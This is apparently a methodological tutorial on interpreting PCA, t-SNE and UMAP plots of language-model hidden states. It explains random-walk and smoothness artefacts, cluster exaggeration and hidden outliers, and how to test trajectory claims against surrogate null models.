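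Economists face the same problem when they use PCA to look for a few common causes behind many economic series. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, show that a few components account for nearly all the variation in wandering series that have no common cause, and that standard criteria for counting causes then wrongly indicate that common causes exist.

### Whether hidden states meet the conditions

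Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein state the result for steps with zero mean and a finite covariance whose rank is much larger than the number of steps. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an answer of 500 tokens roughly meets the rank condition, but a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens does not.

According to a comment below *The purposeful drunkard*, random walks still produce smooth PCA curves when they have far more steps than dimensions, and the algebra supports this for the first few components. A long walk is a sum of cosines, each multiplied by its own random direction. The first few components are clean cosines if the first few of these directions are nearly perpendicular, and in 100 dimensions their typical cosine similarity is already only 0.1. The effect therefore depends much less on the walk's length than on how many dimensions the noise uses.

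Hidden states may not meet that condition. If one rogue dimension supplies most of the squared step length, the first component follows that dimension, and the plot shows its ordinary jagged path. The participation ratio of the steps, computed like that of the states, roughly measures how many dimensions the noise spans. The plot should look random at a ratio of 5 and show an arch from a few dozen upwards.

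The appropriate baseline depends on whether the path runs across layers or across tokens. Each state on a layer path is a running sum, so a random walk is the natural baseline. States on a token path don't accumulate this way, and they stay at roughly the same distance from the mean however long the text gets. The final normalization also fixes their length. A better baseline for token paths is therefore a random walk with a pull towards the centre.

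### The mean-reverting case

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also treat this case, which is the first-order autoregressive path that served as a baseline for turning angles. They write its correlation $\varphi$ as $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull. The components are still cosines in the limit of a long path, but their variances change:

$$\lambda_k \approx \frac{1}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\pi^2k^2/n^2}$$

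The paper has $2\pi k/n$ where this formula has $\pi k/n$, but only $\pi k/n$ matches the paper's result for the random walk when $\alpha = 0$.

The variances of components with $k$ well above $\alpha n/\pi$ fall as $1/k^2$, as in a random walk. Components with $k$ well below that value have nearly equal variances, so PCA returns mixtures of their cosines instead of separating them. The path first moves away from the centre like a random walk. After roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, the pull balances the noise, and the path wanders over a sphere around the centre without returning to it.

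The table gives the shares for a path of 1,000 tokens that has already reached this balance, in the limit of very many dimensions.

| Correlation between neighbours | First component | First two | Plot of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random walk) | 61% | 76% | Parabola |
| 0.999 | 52% | 70% | Slightly deformed parabola |
| 0.99 | 19% | 34% | Strongly deformed |
| 0.9 | 2% | 4% | No recognisable curve |

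The turning angles of 110° to 120° that Hosseini and Fedorenko measured in GPT-2 XL correspond to a correlation of 0.32 or less between successive states. A raw token path with so little correlation should look like a cloud in a PCA plot. If it shows a smooth arch, some part of the state must be changing much more slowly than the rest.

That slow part can be small. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that when the pull is weaker in some directions, those directions dominate the plot. For example, a 1,000-token path might have 90% of its variance in independent noise over 4,096 dimensions and the other 10% in a random walk spread over many dimensions. The first two components would then account for only about 8% of the variance, but a plot of them would still show the arch.

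In economics, *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) reports the same illusion of common causes in series that return slowly to their means. *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) reports misleading results even when this persistence is mild and affects a small part of the data.

### Smoothness and time shifts

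PCA can also produce wave-like components from data that don't come from a random walk. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that this happens when signals are merely smooth, or are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) explains the effect of smoothness by comparing PCA with a filter that keeps slow changes. Most of the variance in a smooth signal lies in its slow changes, and slow waves describe those changes most efficiently. Very different data can therefore have nearly the same components.

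Analysts sometimes add the smoothness themselves. Averaging hidden states over a sliding window makes neighbouring points alike because they share most of their tokens. A running average over all tokens so far does more. If the states are independent with total variance $V$, the averages after $s$ and $t$ tokens (with $s<t$) have a mean squared distance of

$$V\left(\frac1s - \frac1t\right)$$

These squared distances add up along the path, as in a random walk, except that the steps shrink. Plotting the running average turns a shapeless cloud into a smooth curve that settles towards a point, and a reader could easily mistake that curve for a model converging on an answer.

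Time shifts work differently. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the argument for brain recordings. Suppose that every neuron $i$ responds with the same bump $z(t)$, at its own strength $a_i$ and with a small shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

The first component is the bump, and the second is its rate of change, which is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. Plotted against each other, they form a closed loop, even though each neuron rose and fell only once. For a bell-shaped bump whose standard deviation is three times the typical shift, the second component has about 5% of the variance of the first.

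The dimensions of a hidden state could do the same. If many of them react to the start of a new paragraph, some a token or two later than others, a plot averaged over paragraphs would contain a loop. Methods designed to find rotations don't solve this problem, since Dyer and Kording cite a demonstration that one of them, jPCA, finds rotations where there are none.

### The curved layer path in Llama

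In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the hidden state at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, before each of the 64 blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted one PCA to all texts and layers together. They found that the texts followed a common curved path and took this as a sign of structured, low-dimensional computation. Using only the last token excluded the start marker's massive activations, so a single extreme token did not create the first component.

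The random-walk effect can persist even when 1,000 texts are pooled, because all the texts pass through the same blocks in the same order. Suppose each block adds one fixed vector to every text's hidden state, unrelated to the vectors of the other blocks, plus a part that depends on the text. The fixed vectors then form a single random walk of 64 steps in 4,096 dimensions. Plotted on its first two principal components, which capture 76% of its variance, this walk traces a parabola. The text-dependent parts are scattered over many directions and only blur the curve, so all 1,000 texts would follow it even though the order of the blocks would mean nothing. Pooling would help if the texts took independent random walks, because their directions would average out and each path would look jagged on the shared axes.

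The plot's main departure from a parabola may also have a simple explanation, which is that the steps grow. Fernando and Guitchounts report that the path straightens in the later layers, and they measured longer steps in the last third of the model. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that walks with shrinking steps have a long tail at the start, where the steps are large. Reversing such a walk gives one with growing steps and a long tail at the end.

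The paper's rotation counts need the same baseline. For each of the 4,096 dimensions, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted the value against its rate of change over the layers and counted how often the line turned full circle. The average was 10.74 rotations, against about zero when they shuffled the layers. But any quantity plotted this way has to turn clockwise, because it rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while it is negative. Counted the same way, a one-dimensional random walk of 64 points makes about 11 rotations, because its direction in the plot turns by 64° per step on average. The measured 10.74 is therefore what independent updates would give. Shuffling the layers brings the count to zero only if each value keeps its original rate of change, and this removes the forced turning along with any real turning.

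The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment in which Fernando and Guitchounts moved the state to other points in the plotted plane and let the model continue. After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32, the path tended to return towards its usual course, but after changes at layer 0 or 31 it often ended far away. If blocks only added fixed vectors, a displaced path would stay displaced, so the return suggests that the layers respond to the displacement. The abstract places the effect in the lower layers, which fits layer 7 but not layers 15 and 23. The new states contained only their two plotted coordinates and the overall mean, so the test replaced nearly everything the state held about the text. A smaller change might have a different effect.

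### Forty components and half the variance

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, sampled token paths more coarsely, taking one final-layer state per sentence. They collected about 9,800 paths from eight models on several question sets and found that 40 principal components explained about 50% of the variance. They model reasoning in this 40-dimensional space, but describe this as a practical choice and do not insist that reasoning stays inside it.

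For a single random walk, the formula puts 98.5% of the variance in 40 components. The measured share is only 50%, so the random-walk effect did not produce it. The effect could not easily have done so, because the paths have only about four steps each (about 40,000 in total), and a four-step walk has at most four components. Most of the variance in the pool probably comes from differences between texts, tasks and models.

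The 50% figure isn't evidence for low-dimensional reasoning either. If the variance were spread equally over 2,048 directions, 40 components would hold 2% of it, so 50% shows clear anisotropy. But final-layer states are anisotropic whether or not the model is reasoning. A set of unrelated sentences from the same models would be the obvious comparison.

Carson and Reisizadeh also predict each sentence's state from the previous one. A single linear rule explains about 51% of the variance, as it would for an autoregressive path whose neighbouring states have a correlation of 0.71. A model that switches between four linear rules explains 68% on new paths. That improvement is better evidence of structure than the number of components. However, because the rules were fitted to eight models at once, they may partly reflect differences between models or tasks rather than between phases of an argument.

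### Real stages can draw the same curve

An arch does not show that a process is random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, during training. The PCA plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, apart from extra variance in the first component, yet the network learned to correctly classify 71% of its test images.

A path with three real stages can also produce an arch. Suppose a path spends equal time at three points, and the move from the first to the second is perpendicular to the move from the second to the third and just as long. The first component separates the first point from the last, and the second component separates the middle point from both, so the points lie on an arch.

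In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), researchers trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, and varied the number of distinct rules in the training data. Some models first learned a general method, then switched to one specialised to the rules they had seen. In a PCA plot of the models' outputs during training, the second component reversed direction at about the time of the switch.

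In a random walk with equal steps, the second component always turns halfway. In the paper's plots, it turned when each model did best on rules outside its training set, which was after 9,200 of 150,000 training steps with 64 rules and after 34,400 with 512. The paper warns that turning points in such plots can be Lissajous artefacts, and it interprets these only because the separate measurement of performance agrees with them. The plots also changed noticeably with the spacing of the saved models, so even a meaningful curve depends partly on the sampling.

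A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* offers a general reason to expect such agreement. In a process with stages, the first component tends to track progress through the process, and the second then turns near the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had only partly proved this and advises caution.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) reports a pattern that the random-walk artefact does not easily explain. In a network trained on the properties of atomic nuclei, the first two principal components of the vectors for proton numbers separate odd numbers from even ones. PCA of a random walk puts the slowest waves in the leading components, but alternating between odd and even is the fastest change a sequence can make.

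### Checking a curve before interpreting it

The table compares a random walk of 1,000 steps with the three-stage path, without noise. Real paths will usually lie somewhere between the two.

| Check | Random walk | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in components 1, 2 and 3 | 61%, 15%, 7% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| Each component over time | Smooth cosine | Flat stretches with jumps |
| Squared step length kept by the plot | 0.2% | 100% |

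A useful first check is to plot each component against the token number, alongside the cosine $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. If components 1, 2 and 3 follow one, two and three half-waves, the two-dimensional plot shows nothing beyond what a random path would produce. A turning point is more interesting if it moves with an event in the text. For example, if the second component turns when the model corrects itself, the turn should come earlier in answers where the correction comes earlier.

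On a log-log plot of variance against component number, a random walk gives a straight line with a slope of −2, and a mean-reverting path gives a flat stretch followed by the same slope. A different pattern is evidence against a random walk, but a matching one doesn't establish it, because many smooth paths have similar spectra. Onatski and Wang therefore advise comparing the analysis of the values with an analysis of their changes, which for a hidden-state path means also running PCA on the steps. If a few directions dominate the states but not the steps, accumulated noise is the likely explanation. A simulated walk with the same length and step covariance gives a more exact baseline than the formulas, and scrambled versions of the real path are useful for other questions.

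Fitting the PCA to other texts is the strictest of these checks for a token path. A random walk's plot shows smooth curves because PCA fits its axes to that particular walk. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), an introduction to such plots for brain recordings, warns that the axes depend on the data used for fitting, and that loops and curves can come from the projection or from artefacts. A new random walk looks jagged on axes fitted to other data, and if its noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions, the two plotted axes capture about 0.05% of its variance. A curve that recurs in new texts at the same kind of event therefore needs another explanation.

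New texts do not help with a layer path, because each text receives the same fixed additions. The analyst can instead subtract each layer's mean state over many texts before fitting the PCA. This removes the common curve, and any claim about how the model processes a particular text must be based on what remains.

The caption should give the shares of variance and squared step length that the plot leaves out. An arch that accounts for 8% of the variance may be a real slow drift, but the plot omits the other 92%.

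## Reading t-SNE and UMAP plots: clusters, gaps and hidden outliers

A PCA plot discards most dimensions, but two points are always at least as far apart in the full space as they are on the page. This is not true of t-SNE and UMAP plots. Both methods identify which points are near neighbours and arrange the page to keep those neighbours close. They can reveal groups that PCA blurs together, but the size of a gap, the length of a line and the distance to an outlier mean very little.

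### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE starts from the distances between the states $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. For each state $i$, it turns them into probabilities of choosing each other state $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ determines how far the neighbourhood reaches. The analyst sets it indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities in bits. Perplexity is an effective number of neighbours here, much as a language model's perplexity is an effective number of choices for the next token. If a state's probabilities are equal for 30 others and zero for the rest, its perplexity is 30. The software adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to reach the chosen perplexity, so states in sparse regions get wider neighbourhoods.

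t-SNE then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, and defines a matching quantity for the points $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ on the page:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

The software moves the points to minimize the KL divergence $\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This divergence increases much more when neighbours in the original space are placed far apart than when distant points are placed close together.

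The formula makes $q_{ij}$ fall off slowly with distance because a two-dimensional plot has too little room to preserve all the distances between high-dimensional points. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) illustrates this crowding problem with ten equidistant clusters, an arrangement impossible in two dimensions. The slow decline lets t-SNE push moderately distant points much further apart.

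The software starts from an initial layout, exaggerates the attraction between neighbours for a while and then moves the points step by step until they settle. Because the minimization has many local solutions, different initial layouts can produce different plots.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced, links each state only to its $k$ nearest neighbours. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance from state $i$ to neighbour $j$ and $\rho_i$ is the distance to its nearest neighbour, the link has the weight

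$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The software chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP combines the weights $a$ and $b$ of the two directions into $a+b-ab$, then arranges the points so that strong links are short and unlinked points lie apart. To save time, it pushes apart only a random sample of points.

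A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points can pack together. McInnes and colleagues call it essentially aesthetic. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) says the main practical difference from t-SNE is UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes clusters more compact. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses UMAP to study a model's training, warns that UMAP also evens out differences in density.

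### Why strong and weak clusters can look the same

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) measures the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 when there is no separation.

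In an example with two groups of 10 states, any two states are a distance of 1 apart if they are in the same group and 2 apart if they are in different groups, so the silhouette score is 0.5. At a perplexity of about 12.6, t-SNE assigns, for each state, a probability of 0.1 to each of the 9 others in its group and 0.01 to each of the 10 in the other group.

Adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-100/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The probabilities, the perplexity and the possible plots therefore stay the same.

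| Added to every squared distance | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score | t-SNE probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 0.11 | 0.1 and 0.01 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 | 0.1 and 0.01 |

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered data set and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, another data set exists whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times as large and whose t-SNE solutions are identical at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. They built such a counterpart to a data set of 2,638 blood cells, and the two plots were almost indistinguishable. The order of each cell's neighbours was also the same, so comparing neighbour rankings would not have revealed the difference.

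Changing the random seed or the perplexity can't reveal the difference either, because the two data sets share all their solutions.

Adding a constant to all the distances between points leaves every link in UMAP unchanged, because its formula subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. t-SNE has a similar property, but for squared distances. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP plots of the blood cells and their impostor showed similar clusters in different positions.

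### Where the added constant comes from

Hidden states can acquire such a constant naturally. Suppose each state has a part shared by all tokens on the same topic and an independent part, with total variance $N$, that changes at every token. The independent part adds $2N$ to the expected squared distance between any two tokens. In the last row of the table, the difference between the groups accounts for only 3 of the 104 units of squared distance, yet t-SNE could still show two separate clusters.

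The added amount is only roughly constant. If the independent part follows a bell curve and has participation ratio $PR$, the standard deviation of the addition is $\sqrt{2/PR}$ times its mean. With an average addition of 100, the standard deviation is about 2.2 if the noise fills 4,096 dimensions equally, and 20 if the noise effectively fills only 50. A standard deviation of 2.2 would blur a difference of 3 between the groups, and one of 20 would hide it. Noise dominated by a few dimensions can therefore hide clusters that evenly spread noise would leave visible.

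This insensitivity to noise is useful when the independent part is irrelevant to the research question. Bergam and colleagues plotted two bell-shaped clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became nearly equal as the number of dimensions grew, but the t-SNE plot hardly changed. In a hidden state, however, the independent part may include the identity of the current word, which the model needs.

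Many analysts reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE. PCA discards some of the added distance, so the equivalence is no longer exact, but Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores.

### Small changes that transform a plot

Nearly identical data can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two layouts t-SNE can produce with $n$ points can come from two data sets whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In their demonstration with 200 points that were almost equally far apart, changes of at most 1% produced very different plots. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data.

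High-dimensional states are often nearly equidistant. If 4,096 dimensions vary independently and equally, the squared distances between tokens vary by only about 2% around their mean. A weak but systematic pattern in those small differences can then determine the whole layout of the plot.

A single added point can also hide the clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters cleanly. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, although a PCA plot barely changed. Independent states with total variance $V$ have squared distances of about $2V$ from one another but only about $V$ from their mean, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. t-SNE therefore assigned it much of the probability that it had spread over their other neighbours.

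The proof covers the extreme case of a perplexity of 1, where all of a point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour. One data set has no clusters and another has a silhouette score of 0.42, but they have identical t-SNE solutions once each set's mean is added to it as an extra point. The experiments suggest that the problem persists at ordinary perplexities. In UMAP, adding one such point had less effect, but adding several could change the clusters' shapes considerably.

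When Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) added one point to sets of 1,000 in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, the other points moved by only 4% to 7% of the layout's overall size. This appears to be the opposite result, but they added ordinary points and started the second run from the first layout. Both results can hold because an ordinary point is not the nearest neighbour of all the others.

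Plotting averages alongside individual tokens can create this problem. The average of 20 independent states has a squared distance of about $1.05V$ from any other token, so it is closer to that token than most tokens are to one another. Averages for sentences or whole answers belong in a separate plot.

### Why extreme outliers look ordinary

t-SNE treats outliers very differently from points near the mean. Each state's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1, so even an extremely distant state has a total of at least $1/2n$ in the averaged probabilities $p_{ij}$. On the page, its total $q_{ij}$ shrinks towards zero as it moves away from the others. The mismatch pulls it back towards the cloud.

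Bergam and colleagues define an outlier's severity as the width of the empty band separating it from the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that in a large t-SNE plot the severity cannot exceed about 3.27, whatever the data. In practice it was seldom above 0.2, and some outliers landed among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate from the rest.

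The start token in the LLaMA2-7B example has a length of about 3,044, while ordinary states lie about 27 apart. Its severity is therefore above 100, but a t-SNE plot could show it as an ordinary point at the edge of a cluster.

The same property keeps distant outliers from distorting the rest of the plot. Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 of them to vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles, and the five topics remained as distinct as before. Adding 220 points made from averages, however, roughly halved the plot's silhouette score.

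UMAP also hid distant outliers in their experiments, often deeper inside clusters. But an isolated point on a UMAP plot is not necessarily an extreme activation. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) plotted 90,068 hidden states from a Llama model, and a single full stop was so far from the rest that all the others were squeezed into a small area. The plot used cosine similarity, so a large norm could not have been the cause.

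### Paths that turn into strands

Neither t-SNE nor UMAP uses the order of the tokens. According to *Uncovering Temporal Patterns in Visualizations of High-Dimensional Data* (2024), they therefore score relatively poorly at keeping successive points together, and adding time terms to t-SNE improves its scores. For hidden states, however, such terms would build in the continuity that an analyst may want to test.

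Token paths can form strands even without them, because successive tokens are often near neighbours. The table shows how much probability t-SNE gives to nearby tokens in a first-order autoregressive path. The values are for a token in the middle of a 1,000-token path, at a perplexity of 30 and in the limit of very many dimensions.

| | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the next token, relative to a distant one | 32% | 84% |
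| Probability given to the two adjacent tokens | 40% | 67% |
| Probability given to tokens more than 20 positions away | 14% | 32% |

When the hidden states of adjacent tokens have a correlation of 0.3, they are only slightly closer together than those of distant tokens, and a PCA plot shows a cloud. But t-SNE assigns two-thirds of each token's neighbour probability to the tokens just before and after it, so it can turn the cloud into strands that look like continuous reasoning. When the hidden states have fewer effective dimensions, some distant tokens are close by chance and receive some of this probability.

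Reducing the data with PCA first makes strands more likely. In a random walk of 1,000 steps, the first 50 components keep about 99% of the variance in position but only 5% of the squared step length, so successive points lie much closer together relative to their distances from other points.

### Gaps in continuous paths

A t-SNE plot can also break a continuous path. Liu and colleagues added a point to an existing plot of two overlapping clusters, keeping the other points fixed and finding the best position for the new one. They then moved the new point in the original space along the straight line from one cluster's centre to the other's. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its best position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other.

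They explain the jump by calculating the forces on a point near the middle. If the two clusters are centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ on the page, the force on a point at $y$ is approximately

$$\frac{y_{\parallel} - y_{\perp} + \varepsilon\,\theta}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

where $y_{\parallel}$ is the part of $y$ along the line between the clusters, $y_{\perp}$ is the part across it, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much more the new point resembles the first cluster. The force pushes the point back onto the line but away from its middle. The middle is therefore unstable, like the top of a ridge, and a tiny change in $\varepsilon$ decides which way the point goes.

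A hidden state that drifts steadily from one topic to another could therefore appear to jump across a gap. A reader might mistake the jump for a sudden insight or a change of strategy, even though the steps in the full space were all the same size. In another test, t-SNE split 1,000 points from a smooth rolled-up sheet into two pieces, even at a perplexity of 150.

Liu and colleagues also describe a second kind of break when the perplexity is too low. The forces then balance in many small regions, where points get stuck and form islands at arbitrary locations. UMAP has a similar problem when $k$ is small. McInnes and colleagues compare its false structures to constellations and advise particular care with fewer than 500 points, and many single answers have fewer tokens than that.

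These plots can also split real data with a known continuous order into separate clusters. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue. t-SNE, and to a lesser extent UMAP, showed separate clusters, while PHATE, a method designed for gradual change, showed the continuous development. PHATE may be a better choice for an analyst who expects a gradual path.

Unfamiliar states can also end up in the wrong cluster. Liu and colleagues plotted a network's vectors for photographs of objects and images of textures together. Some textures landed inside the tight clusters for deer, trucks and cars, although in the original space they resembled both the photographs and the textures. The states for a few lines of code in a prose answer could likewise land in a cluster of prose states.

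### What the methods do well

t-SNE provably recovers clusters that are clear enough. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, summarize the condition: distances within each cluster must all be close to one value, and distances between clusters must be much larger. They know of no comparable result for UMAP. Trajectories rarely meet this condition, because a long strand contains both very short and very long distances.

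The guarantee that clear clusters in the data produce clusters in the plot also does not hold in reverse, so clusters in the plot do not establish that the data contain clear ones. Coda and colleagues add that when clusters in the data are weak, running the initial exaggerated stage for too long can create false clusters.

Still, t-SNE and UMAP often find groups that PCA misses. De Bodt and colleagues plotted language-model vectors for 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. t-SNE and UMAP showed clusters for subjects such as mathematics and video games. PCA didn't separate them clearly, because its two components captured less than 7% of the variance. Across their four data sets, t-SNE preserved near neighbours best, while PCA and a method that preserves distances kept the overall arrangement best. De Bodt and colleagues conclude that such plots are useful for suggesting hypotheses,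 which then need to be tested separately.

### Checking the plot

To compare several texts, an analyst should put their hidden states in one plot. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) pools all the states, reduces their dimensionality together and then reconnects each path. It calculates every measurement from the original vectors, which is essential because a path's length and directness in the plot have no fixed relation to their true values.

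The analyst should repeat the plot with several random seeds and a wide range of perplexities. An island that appears only at low perplexity is probably false. Liu and colleagues score how sensitive each point's position is to tiny changes in the data, and recommend a perplexity around the value where the highest scores begin to level off. That value was 25 for a set of 421 cells and 95 for a larger set, so no single default suits all data. Their second score measures how far a point jumps after a moderate change in the data, and it accurately marked the false break in the rolled-up sheet.

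Neighbour precision and recall measure how faithfully a plot preserves each token's neighbours. Precision is the share of a token's neighbours on the page that are also its neighbours in the full space. Recall is the share of its neighbours in the full space that are still nearby on the page. Precision is low when the plot places tokens together that are not true neighbours, and recall is low when it separates those that are. If the 10 nearest tokens on the page are compared with the 10 nearest in the full space, the two scores are always equal, so it is better to count all tokens within a fixed radius on the page. If that circle holds 40 tokens, including 9 of the 10 true neighbours, recall is 90% but precision is only 23%.

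On a token path, high scores can come entirely from successive tokens, so a plot could score well by preserving every short strand while arranging the strands arbitrarily. The analyst should therefore recalculate the scores, excluding tokens within, say, 20 positions of each token.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, use precision and recall for a different purpose. They check whether the neighbour links match known labels, such as topics, before any layout exists. Their precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. If the links already mix the topics, no layout based on them can reliably separate the topics. If the links keep them apart but the plot doesn't, the layout is at fault. In the example with two groups, this precision is 0.9 in every row of the table, so it can't reveal how strong the clusters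 are.

The analyst should calculate the silhouette score from distances in the original space, using groups defined by the text rather than by the islands in the plot. Even this score does not establish a gap, because points spread evenly along a straight line and cut into two halves score about 0.63, higher than the two separate groups in the example.

To test whether a gap is real, the analyst can find the centres of the two groups in half of the texts, then project the states from the other texts onto the line through those centres. Two peaks with few states between them support separate clusters, while an even spread suggests a continuous path that was broken in the plot. Using different texts matters because, in thousands of dimensions, a line fitted to a small sample can separate even random points. To check a claimed jump within one answer, the analyst can compare the step across the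 gap with the other steps in the original space. If that step is of ordinary length, the hidden state did not jump at that layer.

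## Testing a trajectory claim against paths with no structure

Simple formulas give the directness and turning angle of an idealized random path, but they leave out the uneven variance, extreme tokens and repeated words found in real hidden states. To account for these, the analyst can build artificial paths from the real data, keeping some properties of the original paths and randomizing the rest. The artificial paths then go through the same normalization, measurements and plots as the real ones. If a result also appears in the artificial paths, it is not evidence that the real paths have a property the artificial ones lack.

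### From artificial paths to a p-value

The analyst makes $S$ artificial paths, measures the same quantity on each and counts the $k$ paths whose value is at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{S+1}$$

With 19 artificial paths the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 1,000 it is about 0.001.

*Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026) defines the size of a test as the rate at which it rejects a true null hypothesis. An analyst can measure this rate by testing extra artificial paths as if they were real. At a threshold of 0.05, about 10 of 200 artificial paths should be significant. If 60 are, the procedure is faulty. A common mistake is to fit the normalization to the real path and reuse it for the artificial ones.

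A small p-value justifies rejecting only the null model used to compute it. The path under test could itself be noise, such as an autoregressive path of 100 steps whose neighbouring states have a correlation of 0.9.

| Path | Turning angle | Directness |
|---|---|---|
| Path under test | 93° | 0.032 |
| Its states in random order | 120° | 0.010 |
| Its step lengths with random directions | 90° | 0.10 |
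| New autoregressive noise with the same correlation | 93° | 0.032 |

The path is three times as direct as one through the reordered states, but only a third as direct as one that moves in random directions. In thousands of dimensions both differences would be highly significant, so a researcher could report purposeful movement from the first comparison or constant backtracking from the second, but only the last null model leads to the right conclusion.

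### What each null model can reject

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Explanation that a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved states in random order | Every state, and so the mean, covariance, clusters and extreme tokens | Order | The positions of the states are enough |
| Same step lengths, random directions | Step lengths | Anisotropy and any pull towards the mean | The path is a random walk with equal noise in all directions |
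| Autoregressive noise with matched covariance | Covariance and the correlation between neighbours | Extreme tokens, repeated words, longer memory | Smooth noise of this kind is enough |
| Scrambled text | The trained model and the tokens | Word order and meaning | These tokens in this model are enough |
| Untrained model | The text and the architecture | Everything learned | The architecture is enough |

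Reordering the saved states can't test measures that ignore order, such as the participation ratio, the silhouette score and the variance shares of a PCA, because they come out exactly the same. Reordering the steps between them keeps the steps' lengths and their sum, so directness stays the same and only turning angles and the shape of the route can change.

To randomize directions, the analyst replaces each real step with a random vector of the same length, drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution before scaling. This spreads the steps evenly over all dimensions, which real steps never do. A better version keeps each real step but flips its sign at random. This keeps the variance in the same directions as in the real path and reduces the average cosine between successive steps to zero.

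Autoregressive noise takes more work. An answer of 500 tokens is far too short for estimating how each of 4,096 dimensions depends on all the others, so it is easier to treat the principal components separately:

1. Take the principal directions and their variances $\lambda_j$ from a reference corpus.
2. For each component, estimate the correlation $\varphi_j$ between successive tokens from the real paths.
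3. Draw the first value from a bell curve with variance $\lambda_j$.
4. Generate each later value as $x_t = \varphi_j x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\lambda_j(1-\varphi_j^2)}\,z_t$, where each $z_t$ is a new random number with variance 1.
5. Rotate the result back to the original dimensions and add the mean.

Phase randomization is an alternative if the real path has longer memory. It splits each dimension into waves, shifts each wave by a random amount that is the same in all dimensions, and adds the waves back together. This keeps the correlations at every distance along the path, within and between dimensions.

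Both methods assume that the statistics stay the same along the text, but in language models they change. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions describe the states at a given position across many texts. The number rose steadily with position in two models, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial version with fixed statistics. A path can therefore differ from noise with fixed statistics merely because the start of a text differs from its end. Fitting the noise separately to early, middle and late tokens reduces the problem.

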